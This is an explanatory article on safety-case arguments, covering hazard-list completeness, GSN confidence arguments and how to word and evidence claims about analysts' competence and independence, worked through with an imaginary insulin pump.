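# Claims of analyst competence and independence in safety cases

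## Why a safety case says who did the hazard analysis

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, defence equipment and self-driving cars, usually before a large decision such as whether to build the system or put it into service. Most safety cases argue from a list of hazards. The writer shows how the design or the operating rules deal with each hazard, and concludes that the system as a whole is safe enough. This works only if the list leaves out nothing important, and nobody can tell what is missing by inspecting the list itself. Writers therefore give indirect reasons to trust the list, often including that competent analysts drew it up and someone independent checked it.

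*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where developers used to assure safety by following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. Under a safety case, reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator then decides.

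The argument in a safety case is usually inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion probable but not certain. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) places it in the tradition of Stephen Toulmin, who set out the elements of inductive argument in the 1950s. Readers therefore always have to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, whether that evidence is a test result or a statement about the analysts.

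### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Many safety engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the GSN standard. The table gives five of the six core elements, with examples adapted from a small illustrative argument in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues.

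| Element | Drawn as | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The system is acceptably safe to operate |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a claim to the claims below it | Argument over all hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence about hazard 1 |
| Context | Rounded box | Background against which to read a claim or strategy | Hazard list |
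| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | The list of hazards is complete and correct |

The top goal in the diagram is that the system is acceptably safe. The strategy below it splits that goal into one goal per hazard (hazard 1 mitigated, hazard 2 mitigated), each with evidence beneath it, such as a test report. The hazard list is attached to the side of the strategy as context because it defines what "all hazards" means.

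Hawkins and colleagues apply the same structure to an imaginary insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Five goals support it, one each for hypoglycaemia (too little blood sugar), hyperglycaemia (too much), electric shock, infection, and allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

### What a missing hazard does to the argument

Suppose that the people who listed the pump's hazards had not thought of allergic reactions. The diagram would show the four other hazards, each with its claim and evidence, and would have no visible gaps. Nobody would test the materials on skin, because no claim would require it. A reviewer who checked the diagram box by box would find nothing wrong, yet some patients would develop a rash or a worse reaction. Hawkins and colleagues note that leaving out a hazard might invalidate the safety claim. SCSC also says that drawing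 an argument in GSN does not make it true.

Hazard identification, which means finding the ways a system could lead to harm, comes before everything else in the safety case. The definitions in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) cover both finding hazards and listing them, and describe the hazard log as a continually updated record. Here, "hazard list" and "hazard log" mean the same record. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017), a paper on chemical plants, calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

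The completeness claim is that the hazard list omits no hazard that matters. The miniature diagram includes this claim only as an assumption, with nothing to support it. Habli et al. use a similar assumption in a diagram in their work on software safety cases, but say they would expect a fully developed case to include an argument for it. Hawkins and colleagues would put that argument in a separate confidence argument, joined to the hazard list at a marked link.

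### Why nobody can check completeness directly

Checking a hazard list for gaps requires a more complete list, and anyone who had one would already be using it. Accidents may not reveal all the missing hazards either, even by the time the system has gone out of service (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006, *Measuring Hazard Identification*).

Safety engineers disagree about how far this difficulty goes. In a mailing list exchange, Drew Rae argued that an analyst can in theory determine whether an analysis is complete in its own terms, but only with a complete causal model of the system that stays accurate. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, regarded this as an old kind of defeatism. He wrote that engineers were told for thirty years that mathematical methods for software were impractical, yet several firms now routinely deliver critical software that is demonstrably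 free of run-time error. In Ladkin's view, any decent method of hazard analysis includes a usually informal test of relative completeness.

Hawkins and colleagues divide one group of insulin pump overdoses into those that follow a patient's command and those that do not. Logically, the division covers every case. But some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and if an attacker sends one, the definitions may not make clear which branch the overdose belongs to. The analysis can be complete relative to a description of the pump even though the description leaves out the attacker. Ladkin is right that analysts can often show this relative completeness, and a safety case should include it where they can. But it is not enough to support the completeness claim, which is about the pump in the world. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor had the more modest aim that analysts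 should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate.

### The indirect grounds

No one can directly check that a hazard analysis is complete, so people base the argument for completeness on the method the analysts followed, the information they had, who they were, what independent checkers found, and what later went wrong.

Two methods dominate in the process industries. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks what would follow if each part of a design departed from its intended behaviour. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each component could fail and what would happen then. Both methods make analysts look in places they might have skipped, but Cameron and colleagues state that neither guarantees completeness. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other long-established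 tools rest on assumptions about what causes accidents, and that those assumptions no longer cover complex systems run by computers.

A hazard analysis is also limited by the information available to the team. Caseley and colleagues list the inputs to hazard identification besides the method: descriptions of the system and its surroundings, design documents, earlier hazard lists, and past experience in the form of checklists, incident reports and users' accounts. A team working from an outdated drawing will analyse an earlier version of the system instead of the current one.

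The method supplies questions and the documents supply facts, but the analysts still have to think of the answers. Cameron and colleagues count the quality of human imagination among the main difficulties with HAZOP and FMEA. The analysts' competence is therefore a real reason to trust the analysis. An unusual comparison by Caseley and colleagues shows how far it falls short of a guarantee. They studied two contractors competing for the same British defence contract, each of which drew up its own hazard list from the same user requirement and under the same safety standard. An assessor for the ministry judged the leading safety engineers on both teams to be at least of practitioner level, and the teams spent 344 and 350 hours on related safety tasks.

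Halfway through, setting aside some optional features that the ministry later dropped, one team had 45 hazards and the other 33. Only 22 were common to both. Caseley and colleagues then borrowed a technique that biologists use to count animals. Of the second team's 33 hazards, the first team had also found 22, or two-thirds. If the first team had found two-thirds of all the hazards there were, its 45 imply a total of 45 × 33 / 22, or about 68. In general,

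estimated total = (hazards found by team 1 × hazards found by team 2) / hazards found by both.

Together the teams had found 56 hazards, so by this estimate both had missed about a dozen. By the end of the phase, the lists held 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total was then 47, and each team had found roughly 85 to 88 per cent of it. Excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, both ordinary hazards, were among those that only one team had listed.

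Some of the mismatch came from differences between the two designs, and matching one team's wording to the other's took judgement. The estimate of 47 is also better read as a low one, because it assumes that the teams worked independently and that all hazards were equally easy to find. If some hazards are obvious to everyone, the lists overlap more and the estimated total falls. Both teams used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they may well have missed the same hazards, and the figures can't reflect a hazard that neither team could have imagined. This bias matters for any argument that relies on independent checks. The second list was still useful, because the ministry told the winning contractor about some of the hazards it might have missed.

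Later incidents are the only ground for judging a hazard analysis that comes from outside the analysis itself. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. For each contributing factor, they judged whether HAZOP, FMEA or either of two other methods would have identified it. They judged that 55 per cent of the factors would have been identified overall, with 66 per cent for physical causes and 33 per cent for causes in management and information. Because these are judgements and no team ran the analyses in full, the figures describe the methods better than they describe any particular group of analysts. Incidents are also an awkward measure because they come late, and because an accident does not by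 itself show that the analysts missed something. The company may have listed the hazard and then controlled it badly.

People are one of the five grounds, but two of the others also depend on them. A HAZOP depends on the team that runs it, and an independent check depends on the checker. A weak team can get poor results from a good method, and even a skilled team can't make up for design documents it never received.

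### Competence and independence

Competence here means the ability to do a given task on a given kind of system. A competence claim is the claim that the people who did or checked the hazard identification were able to do it well. *Why is competence important?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes competence as a combination of skills, experience and knowledge, and ties it to performing activities "to a recognised standard on a regular basis". The guidance adds that training is not enough without practice. Experience is not enough either, since Caseley and colleagues report that in one of the earlier experiments they reviewed, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

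Independence is freedom from ties that could bias a person's judgement. Hardly anyone is free of all such ties, so anyone claiming independence needs to state which ones the analysts or their checkers were free of. The US National Academies describe independence, for teams that check software, as freedom to operate without interference or restraint. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which introduces the agency's independent checking of software, follows a three-part definition. Technical independence means the checkers form their own view of the work. Managerial independence means a separate organisation runs the check and chooses what to examine, and financial independence means the developer does not control the budget.

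Competence and independence can each be present without the other. The engineer who wrote an insulin pump's dosing software may know better than anyone how it can deliver too much insulin, and so be highly competent to look for that hazard, but she is not independent if her bonus depends on the pump going on sale in March. An auditor from an outside firm who has no stake in the pump and doesn't know its makers is independent, but if he has spent twenty years on railway signals, he may not know that a change of infusion site can alter how fast the body absorbs insulin. Safety cases sometimes treat independence as evidence of competence. In one of their example diagrams, Habli et al. support the competency of a testing team with claims about its qualifications and its independence from the designers. The team's independence is a reason to believe that it will not hide a hazard, but it has no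 bearing on whether the team can find one.

### Process evidence and product evidence

A stress test on the pump's casing is product evidence, because it is about the system itself. An analyst's work history and the attendance record of a HAZOP meeting are process evidence, because they are about how the work was done and who did it. Claims of competence and independence rest mainly on process evidence.

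*Challenges in Software Certification* calls evidence from the development process circumstantial at best for showing that software is fit for use. Habli et al. agree that good tools and techniques do not necessarily produce a safe product, but they use process evidence to justify trust in test results. A test result supports a claim about the product only if the test was sound, and a flawed method, an unreliable tool or incompetent staff can make it unsound. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna describe how doubt about one engineer's work extends to other checks by the same engineer, with an effect on the top-level claim that may be insignificant or catastrophic. They propose looking for such dependencies before the safety case is issued.

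The claim that a hazard list is complete depends more on process evidence than most claims in a safety case do, because engineers mostly gather product evidence about hazards that someone has already listed. A test can expose a gap in the list if the system fails unexpectedly, but passing every test provides little evidence about hazards that nobody thought to test for. Before a system enters service, much of the support for completeness therefore has to be process evidence, even if it is circumstantial.

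### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Developers and governments have taken an interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Buhl and colleagues sketch what such a safety case might contain. Their list of evidence includes a risk identification report that covers the method, the classification of risks and outside verification. Much the same material supports a hazard list elsewhere.

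The insulin pump has one purpose, and its safety argument can refer to a document that describes the types of patient and the places where they will use it. The analysts can work through that document. They have no comparable description for a frontier model, which, as Buhl and colleagues observe, typically goes out to a very large number of users who can put it to open-ended use. Some of the model's possible failures also have no precedent, so the analysts cannot draw up a checklist for them from past incidents, and methods built around known causes of accidents may not prompt the right questions. The completeness claim therefore depends more on the analysts. Their competence is also harder to establish, because competence is specific to a kind of system and few people have a long record with frontier models.

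## Placing and wording the claim

Suppose a HAZOP team has listed the hazards of an insulin pump, and the writer of the safety case wants to add that "the team was suitably qualified". The writer has to decide where in the argument to put this claim, and whether to word it so that a reader could find it to be false. Safety engineers have a good answer about where to put it, but they have paid less attention to the wording, and most published patterns allow wording close to this.

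### Two arguments instead of one

Hawkins and colleagues separate the safety argument from the confidence argument, and call the pair an assured safety argument. The safety argument explains how the system's design and operation deal with each hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the test reports, hazard list and reasoning in the safety argument.

Writers have usually put claims about a system's safety and claims about the evidence for it into one diagram. Hawkins and colleagues object that this allows anything with a possible bearing on safety to be included. Writers add items just in case, and the argument grows until a missing step is hard to notice. A reviewer who reads a box about staff training can't easily tell whether the training protects patients, by teaching nurses to set the pump, or supports a document, by teaching analysts to run a HAZOP.

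Hawkins and colleagues therefore restrict the goals of the safety argument to claims about the system, its parts and their properties, such as "The risk of electric shock is adequately mitigated." This excludes "The team was suitably qualified", because the pump would be just as safe if a different team had written the same list. Documents such as test reports may enter the safety argument only as solutions or context. Everything in the confidence argument must relate to a particular point in the safety argument. General praise of the company's engineers therefore belongs in neither argument.

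### Three kinds of assertion

Whenever a writer draws a line between two boxes in a GSN diagram, the line makes an assertion that may need defending. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- An asserted inference links a goal to the goals below it. In the pump's argument, the writer asserts that dealing with the credible hazards is enough to make the pump adequately safe.
- An asserted context links a goal or strategy to background material. By attaching a hazard list, the writer asserts that it is the right list for this argument.
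- An asserted solution links a goal to evidence. By citing a stress test, the writer asserts that the results are enough to show that a component can withstand its operating forces.

An assurance claim point is a small black mark on a line in the argument diagram, labelled to identify the matching confidence argument. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) standardised it. The confidence argument may be a separate diagram, a goal in the same diagram or a paragraph of text, so a small company can use the method without drawing much. For an inference, the mark belongs on the line between the parent goal and the strategy, because the lower goals support the parent jointly. For writers who use another notation, *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.3*, from the software standards body OMG, provides a similar "metaClaim" reference for claims about an assertion,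 such as how much confidence it deserves.

### Why the claim belongs at the hazard list

A claim about the competence of the people who identified the hazards belongs in the confidence argument for the line that joins their hazard list to the strategy, because their competence is a reason to believe the list. The people who ran the stress test produced a different document, so a claim about their competence belongs at the line to that solution. A sentence about "the team" meant to cover the whole project doesn't belong at any single line, and the writer has to split it according to what each group produced.

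Hawkins and colleagues separate the completeness of the hazard list from the inference that rests on it. At the claim point for the inference, ACP.S1, the writer defends the strategy of arguing hazard by hazard. They regard this defence as simple because safety engineers widely accept the strategy. At the claim point for the list, ACP.A2, the writer defends the claim that the list is complete and correct. Of these two defences, a claim of analyst competence supports only the second.

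Safety engineers have been slow to stop assuming completeness. An example in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) includes "All credible hazards have been identified" as an assumption. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) has a worked example about software that controls an aircraft's brakes and fuel. A separate confidence module contains the claim that engineers have identified all the ways the software may contribute to each hazard, but the completeness of the list of system hazards is still an assumption.

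Analysts' CVs are evidence, but a writer may also attach them to the hazard list as context. SCSC's 2021 standard treats this kind of placement as an error, because context explains how to read a claim and does not support it. The CVs need to sit under a goal in the confidence argument.

### The steps of a confidence argument

Hawkins and colleagues give a pattern for the confidence argument behind a solution, and they adapt it for context. The pattern first divides confidence into trustworthiness, which means freedom from flaw, and appropriateness, which means that the item is right for its use in the argument. A stress-test report is trustworthy if the testers followed the procedure and recorded the results correctly. It is appropriate if the test applied the forces that the component will meet in service. They think trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and they list both so that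 writers consider both.

The same three claims then appear under each heading:

1. There is credible support, meaning positive reasons to believe that the item is trustworthy or appropriate.
2. The writer has identified the assurance deficits, which are the gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence.
3. The deficits that remain are acceptable.

To support the third claim, the writer argues for each deficit that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the safety argument is not very sensitive to the deficit, or both. Counter-evidence matters because the missing evidence might have revealed a problem. For example, if nobody has checked whether a program can get stuck in an endless loop, the writer should ask how likely such a check would be to find one.

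Hawkins and colleagues work through part of this for the pump's design document. One deficit in its trustworthiness is that the word processor might have corrupted the file. They answer that users have reported no such faults and that testing the finished pump would expose an error in the document. One deficit in its appropriateness is that patients might alter their pumps, so the document would no longer describe them. They reply that nobody has reported tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

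When neither answer is available, the company can change the design, limit how people use the system, add an independent line of support to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. The company will never close every gap, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that it may stop when the cost of further work is out of proportion to the risk.

### Working out ACP.A2

Hawkins and colleagues state the claim at ACP.A2 but do not develop it. SCSC's 2021 standard splits it into ACP.A2a, which is on the line to the hazard list and covers appropriateness, and ACP.A2b, which is on the list itself and covers trustworthiness. The standard develops neither claim. The version below is new and applies Hawkins and colleagues' pattern to an imaginary pump, the P4, with all details invented.

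The P4 runs software release 2.3 and has a Bluetooth link. It delivers insulin in three modes: a slow background flow, an extra dose for a meal or a correction, and priming, when the patient fills the tube before use. A HAZOP team analysed the pump between 2 and 20 March 2026, and the company issued the hazard list on 27 March.

The writer claims at ACP.A2a that this is the right list for an argument about the P4 with release 2.3 in routine use. The writer supports this claim by comparing the list with the safety argument. Both should name the same model, release, types of patient and places of use. Even an excellent list that the company wrote for an earlier pump could fail this comparison.

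At ACP.A2b the writer claims that the list is free from flaws, the most worrying of which would be a missing entry. The five indirect grounds for completeness, ranging from the method to later incidents, support this claim. The competence claim is therefore one branch among several, three steps below the claim point. The writer argues that the list is complete and correct because it is trustworthy, and that it is trustworthy because it has credible support, including analysts who were able to find the hazards of this pump.

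Some of the assurance deficits might look like this:

| Deficit | Is counter-evidence unlikely? | Is the safety argument insensitive to the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The company may have changed the pump after the HAZOP (ACP.A2a) | Yes, if the change log shows no later change to the pump | No, since a new function could bring a hazard that no goal covers |
| Nobody on the team had cared for patients with diabetes (ACP.A2b) | Unknown until someone with that experience reviews the list | No |
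| The project manager was able to delete entries before issue (ACP.A2b) | Yes, if the list matches the minutes of the sessions | No |
| The team may have missed a cause of overdose (ACP.A2b) | More likely than not, if incident reports on similar pumps contain no cause that is absent from the list | Partly, if a hardware limit caps the insulin delivered per hour whatever the cause |

The main difference from the design document is in the right-hand column. Engineers would probably discover an error in the document when they tested the pump, so the argument was not very sensitive to it. But tests seldom expose a missing hazard. The argument has low sensitivity to one only where some protection works against hazards that nobody listed, as the cap on insulin does, though the cap does nothing for a patient who is allergic to the adhesive. The writer therefore has to rely mostly on the middle column,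 so somebody has to look for counter-evidence.

The second row has no good answer in either column, so the company has to act. The obvious step is to hold another session with a diabetes nurse and record which hazards it adds to the list. If the nurse adds several, the original claim about the team was too strong, and the writer learns this before the pump goes on sale.

### What to claim about the people

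The branch about people still needs content. Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, offer a reusable pattern, which they built from interviews with safety experts and from sixteen checklists used in aerospace, avionics, railways and defence. Their running example is a hazard log. They argue for its trustworthiness from the people who created or verified it, the process, the tools, the structure of its content and its past use. For the people, they ask for four claims:

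- Past knowledge: they have created or verified such a log before in a similar setting, which the writer must state.
- Competency: they have the skills and training to produce the log. CVs may support this.
- Independence: the people who created the log and the people who verified it are independent of each other.
- Domain experience: they have the experience of the field that the work requires.

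Claiming past knowledge and domain experience separately is useful because they may come from different people. For example, an engineer who has kept hazard logs for dialysis machines has relevant past knowledge but may know little about insulin, while a diabetes nurse has domain experience but may never have seen a hazard log.

The pattern is weaker on independence. Nair and colleagues explain the claim as a guarantee that the person who creates the log is not the person who verifies it, so two colleagues with the same manager and bonus scheme would meet it. They borrow some sample questions from a Railway Safety Commission checklist, and one goes a little further by asking whether the reviewer can identify the manager the team reports to. The checklist's questions on competence are less demanding. One asks for records of attendance at hazard workshops. The other asks whether there is information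 on the competency of the personnel, so the answer could be yes even if that information showed they had failed their examinations.

The wording of the goals is also a problem. Each goal has a form such as "there is high confidence that the personnel are competent", and the method calculates the grade of confidence from assessors' scores. Such a goal describes the assessors' opinion, so it can be true of incompetent analysts if the assessors rate them highly.

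Nair and colleagues also place the hazard log differently. Their top claim is that engineers have identified and recorded all the hazards of the system, and they cite the log as a solution (evidence for that claim). Since a log can't show that the team missed nothing, nearly all the support has to come from the confidence argument. The top claim also would not belong in the safety argument under Hawkins and colleagues' rule, because it is about the analysis, not the system. Treating the list as context avoids both problems. In both structures, the claims about people go in the confidence argument for the hazard list, so a writer can use the four headings with Hawkins and colleagues' structure.

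### Where evidence about evidence stops

If a CV supports the claim about an analyst, a reader may ask why anyone should trust the CV. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) met this problem while writing argument templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning components for the British defence laboratory Dstl. In their pattern, a writer who cites a report to support a claim argues both that the report purports to demonstrate the claim and that it is trustworthy. The grounds for trusting it include competent people, good process, tools that track versions, and adequate security. But the evidence for those grounds must also be trustworthy, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that "evidence about evidence could get horribly recursive".

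Hawkins and colleagues' pattern has the same problem at its second step, where the writer claims to have identified the assurance deficits. This is another completeness claim, about doubts instead of hazards, and it depends on the competence of whoever looked for them. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a reader who lacks confidence in a review panel may also lack confidence in the panel's list of doubts. They advise writers not to add complexity out of proportion to the problem.

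A writer has to stop adding layers of support somewhere. Hawkins and colleagues would stop when no reasonable observer would deny that the cited item counts in favour of the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues want each item of evidence to connect to a claim that everyone accepts as fact. For a competence claim, a sensible stopping point is a fact that a reader can check without judging anyone's ability, such as that a named engineer led a HAZOP of an infusion pump in 2024. Whether that experience made her good at the work would still be a matter of judgement even with more certificates, so the writer does better to present the judgement openly.

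Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that where the same grounds for trust recur throughout a case, the writer may collect them under one separate claim. This saves repetition, but it makes many parts of the case depend on a single claim. Their hazard analysis template, for example, lists ten doubts about a hazard analysis with possible responses, and five of the responses rely on "SQEP", a stock phrase in British safety work that stands for suitably qualified and experienced personnel. These people are to review which risks are tolerable, agree who counts as involved in operating the system, find causes, deal with failure rates that are hard to quantify, and make the analysis more complete. If they lack the necessary competence, all five responses are weakened. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that the writer look for such shared weaknesses when assembling the separate confidence arguments.

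### From competent people to a complete list

The argument in the same template is that a hazard analysis is complete and valid if suitably qualified and experienced people follow appropriate methods. Three of the six supporting claims concern the analysis's inputs (the risk criteria, the process and the people), and three concern its outputs (scenarios, causes and controls). The claim about people gets one sentence and a short note on evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues ask the writer to show that the analysts used all reasonable means to make the analysis complete.

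Inferring "the list is complete" from "competent people did it" requires at least four further premises. Any one of them can fail while the other three hold, and the list will then have a gap.

The analysts must have the right competence for this system. A P4 team might know pumps, dosing and electrical safety thoroughly but have learned their trade on models without a radio. If none of them thinks of an attacker who sends a command over Bluetooth, the analysis will miss that hazard even though every statement about their qualifications is true. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly say that a team analysing an autonomous system should include end users, safety experts and people with expertise in the specific types of machine learning in the system.

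The analysts must also have had enough time and the right information. Suppose the team spends most of its three weeks on the background flow and the meal dose, leaves one afternoon for priming, and doesn't reach the case where a patient connects the tube too early and receives the priming dose. The same people would have found this case with two more days. Or suppose they had the two days but worked from issue 6 of the design document, and the engineers changed the priming sequence in issue 7. Hawkins and colleagues list the use of the wrong version as a deficit in the pump's design document, and the error carries over into any hazard list based on that document.

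The method must be able to find hazards of the kind in question. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) gives the fullest treatment of method, with a pattern for turning the steps of an analysis into claims. It covers FMEA; fault tree analysis, which works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it; and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Its example is a train door controller. The FMEA part of the argument contains the claims that the analysts correctly identified a failure mode, "door controller calculates wrong door position", that the engineers revised the design in response, and that they verified the revision. A reader can follow the reasoning from cause to remedy, which is hard to do when a safety case only cites an FMEA report.

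The train example also contains a counterexample. In one combination from the fault tree, the optical encoder and the infrared sensors are both faulty, and the train could leave with its doors open. An FMEA that examines one component at a time might judge each fault tolerable because the other device still works. A skilled team that used only this method would miss the combination even though it applied the method correctly. Gleirscher and Carlan set aside common-cause failures, where one event such as ice disables several parts at once, but note that special variants of the techniques can deal with them.

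Their pattern contains no claim about who carried out the analysis. They put the adequacy of the evidence out of scope and leave to future work how to argue that analysts applied a technique in a trustworthy way. Eighteen master's students tried an early version in six groups, and four of the groups could use it directly. The trial provides some evidence that the pattern is usable, but none about whether the hazard lists were complete. A writer who adopts the pattern still needs claims about people, and can take them from the headings of Nair and colleagues.

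Finally, the hazards the team finds must still be on the list when the company issues it. Suppose an analyst raises the Bluetooth attack in a session and the secretary records it, but a week before release the project manager deletes it as not credible. The team was competent, had the time and used a suitable method, and the list still lacks the hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues leave room for this when their template asks for all "credible" causes. They accept that analysts may ignore very unusual events if someone justifies the omission. Without a record of what was left out and why, a reader can't tell whether an exclusion was sensible or just convenient. This premise depends more on independence than on competence, because the person who decides what is credible may benefit from a short list.

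Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only probable, as the two defence contractors in Caseley and colleagues' comparison illustrate. The premises support the more modest claim that the list probably contains the hazards a team with this competence, time, information and method could be expected to find.

### Rewriting "the team was suitably qualified"

The original sentence is hard to refute because it commits the writer to so little. "The team" could mean three people or thirty. The sentence gives no test for "suitably" and mentions no system or date. Under SCSC's 2021 standard, each goal should contain exactly one claim, and the argument should define vague words, such as "appropriate" or "effective", in terms that a reader can verify. The writer should also check whether words like "all" and "every" claim too much. Excessive caution is a fault too. SCSC gives the example "some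 hazards have been identified", which is true and easy to support but almost useless.

For the P4, five claims could replace the sentence. Each names a role, a task, the system and a date.

| Claim | Premise it serves | It would be false if |
|---|---|---|
| On 2 March 2026, the leader of the P4 HAZOP had led at least three HAZOPs of programmable infusion pumps in the previous five years | Competence for this system | Someone else led one of the three, or one of the pumps had no software |
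| A radio-security engineer analysed the P4's Bluetooth link with the HAZOP team on 9 and 10 March 2026 | Competence for this system | The engineer only read the minutes afterwards |
| Between 2 and 20 March 2026, the HAZOP team analysed all three delivery modes of the P4 from issue 7 of the design document | Time and information | The team never reached priming, or used issue 6 for it |
| On 17 March 2026, the P4 reliability engineer analysed combined failures of the pump's two flow sensors by fault tree | A method able to find such hazards | The fault tree contains only single failures |
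| The P4 hazard list of 27 March 2026 contains every hazard that the HAZOP secretary minuted between 2 and 20 March | Findings kept | Any hazard in the minutes is absent from the list |

The word "every" is safe in the last claim because the minutes are finite and a reader can compare them with the list. Some claims are easy to settle from records and others need a closer look at the work, so the evidence the company should collect depends on the claim. None of them covers independence, which needs its own claims. "The engineer who verified the P4 hazard list on 2 April 2026 had written none of its entries" would satisfy Nair and colleagues, but it leaves out the engineer's pay and reporting line.

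Specific claims also make disagreement more productive. SCSC warns that critics too easily challenge evidence that is itself valid, when they should challenge the inference drawn from it. A reviewer may accept that the leader ran three HAZOPs and still doubt that three are enough, or that they were any good. The writer then has to defend the choice of three, which was hidden behind the word "suitably".

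The dates and version numbers limit how long the claims remain useful. If release 2.4 lets a phone app adjust the background flow, all five claims will still be true, but they will give no reason to think the list covers the app.

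## Gathering evidence of competence

Records can show that the leader of the P4 HAZOP had led three earlier ones, but they and most other staff documents rarely show whether she found the hazards.

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, according to how close each comes to observing a person find hazards.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open | How people fake it, or how it goes stale |
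|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles and CVs | Which roles a person has held | Whether the person did the work well | The author inflates a role, or lists skills last used years ago |
| Certificates and training records | What a person knew on the day of an exam | Whether the person can apply it to this system | Candidates cram and forget, and the technology changes |
| Workshop attendance lists | Who took part in this analysis | Whether they contributed anything | People sign in and leave |
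| Assessment against a written competence standard | That an assessor compared a person's work with stated criteria | Whether people who meet the criteria find more hazards | The assessor is lenient, or the assessment expires |
| Record on comparable systems | What earlier analyses caught and missed | Hazards that have not yet caused an incident | The writer picks the successes |
| Performance on tasks with known answers | The share of known hazards that a person or team finds | Hazards that nobody knows about | The answers leak, or the team practises on them |

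### CVs, certificates and attendance lists

A CV can support a claim about experience if it names the systems and the tasks. The type of system matters because competence may not transfer. HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), issued with the Institution of Engineering and Technology and the British Computer Society, gives the example of a programmer who develops software for vehicle engines. He is not fully competent to write software for a computer-controlled suspension until he learns how one can fail. The guidance also describes how competence decays. People who work well out of habit can stop noticing their limits as technology advances or bad habits set in. A CV will not show whether this has happened.

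Certificates are more uniform than CVs, and an outside body has at least checked something. *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety* (Generowicz, 2013) compares the main certificates in functional safety, the field concerned with control and protection systems that must work correctly to keep people safe. One popular certificate requires an engineering degree, three years' experience, and a three-day course with an exam on the fourth day. Generowicz concludes that none of the certificates measures competence. An exam can test whether a candidate understands the standards and can calculate a failure probability. But a hazard analyst also needs to work well in a team, draw complete requirements out of other people, and judge how a design change affects safety, and an exam can't practicably test these abilities. The International Society of Automation, which issues one set of certificates,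 emphasises that they recognise only education.

HSE advises companies to use certificates to reduce their own assessment work, but not to replace it. It suggests asking whether the exam covered the same technology and industry as the job, and whether it came straight after the training, when it may have tested short-term memory. Some employers also set expiry dates for training. For example, STFC's *SC40*, a safety code from a British research council, lists refresher training in functional safety at least every five years. Repeating a course keeps the training record current, but someone who has not analysed a system since the last course may still be out of practice.

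An attendance list is better evidence than a certificate only because it connects named people to the P4's hazard list. It doesn't show their ability, but without that connection even an excellent CV is irrelevant. Minutes are better evidence than a signature sheet if the secretary records who was present for each part of the design and who raised each hazard.

### Assessment against a written standard

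Companies can also assess their analysts directly. Under HSE's guidance, a company breaks each role into activities, sets criteria for each activity, and has an assessor compare evidence of the person's work with the criteria. The assessor records which criteria the person met, in what context, and any restrictions, such as a need for supervision. The record also includes a plan for further development, any departure from the usual procedure, how long the assessment remains valid, and the assessor's name. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with British law where HSE enforces it.

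A record for the P4's HAZOP leader might state that she meets the criteria for leading a HAZOP of an infusion pump, that her experience is with pumps that have no radio link, that she needs to work with a radio-security engineer on wireless functions, and that the assessment expires in March 2028. This is far more useful to a reviewer than "suitably qualified", mainly because it includes the restriction. HSE's own example also includes one, describing a fictional John Smith as an experienced software designer with no specific expertise in shutdown systems. HSE also asks companies to set competence requirements for the team as a whole, since every member can pass individually while the team still lacks knowledge of a subject it needs.

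The international standards are less specific. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and other standards adapt it to particular industries. According to Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety*, the second edition requires competence of everyone who carries out a defined activity, while the first required it only of those who assess functional safety. The company must now identify all these people. Their competence must suit their specific duties, and the company must keep assessing it and take account of responsibilities and supervision. HSE adds that the standard requires companies to document competence, but Generowicz points out that it does not specify how to define or assess it, so two companies could comply with very different records. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* note that IEC 61511, the version for process plants, covers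 the competence of departments and organisations as well as individuals.

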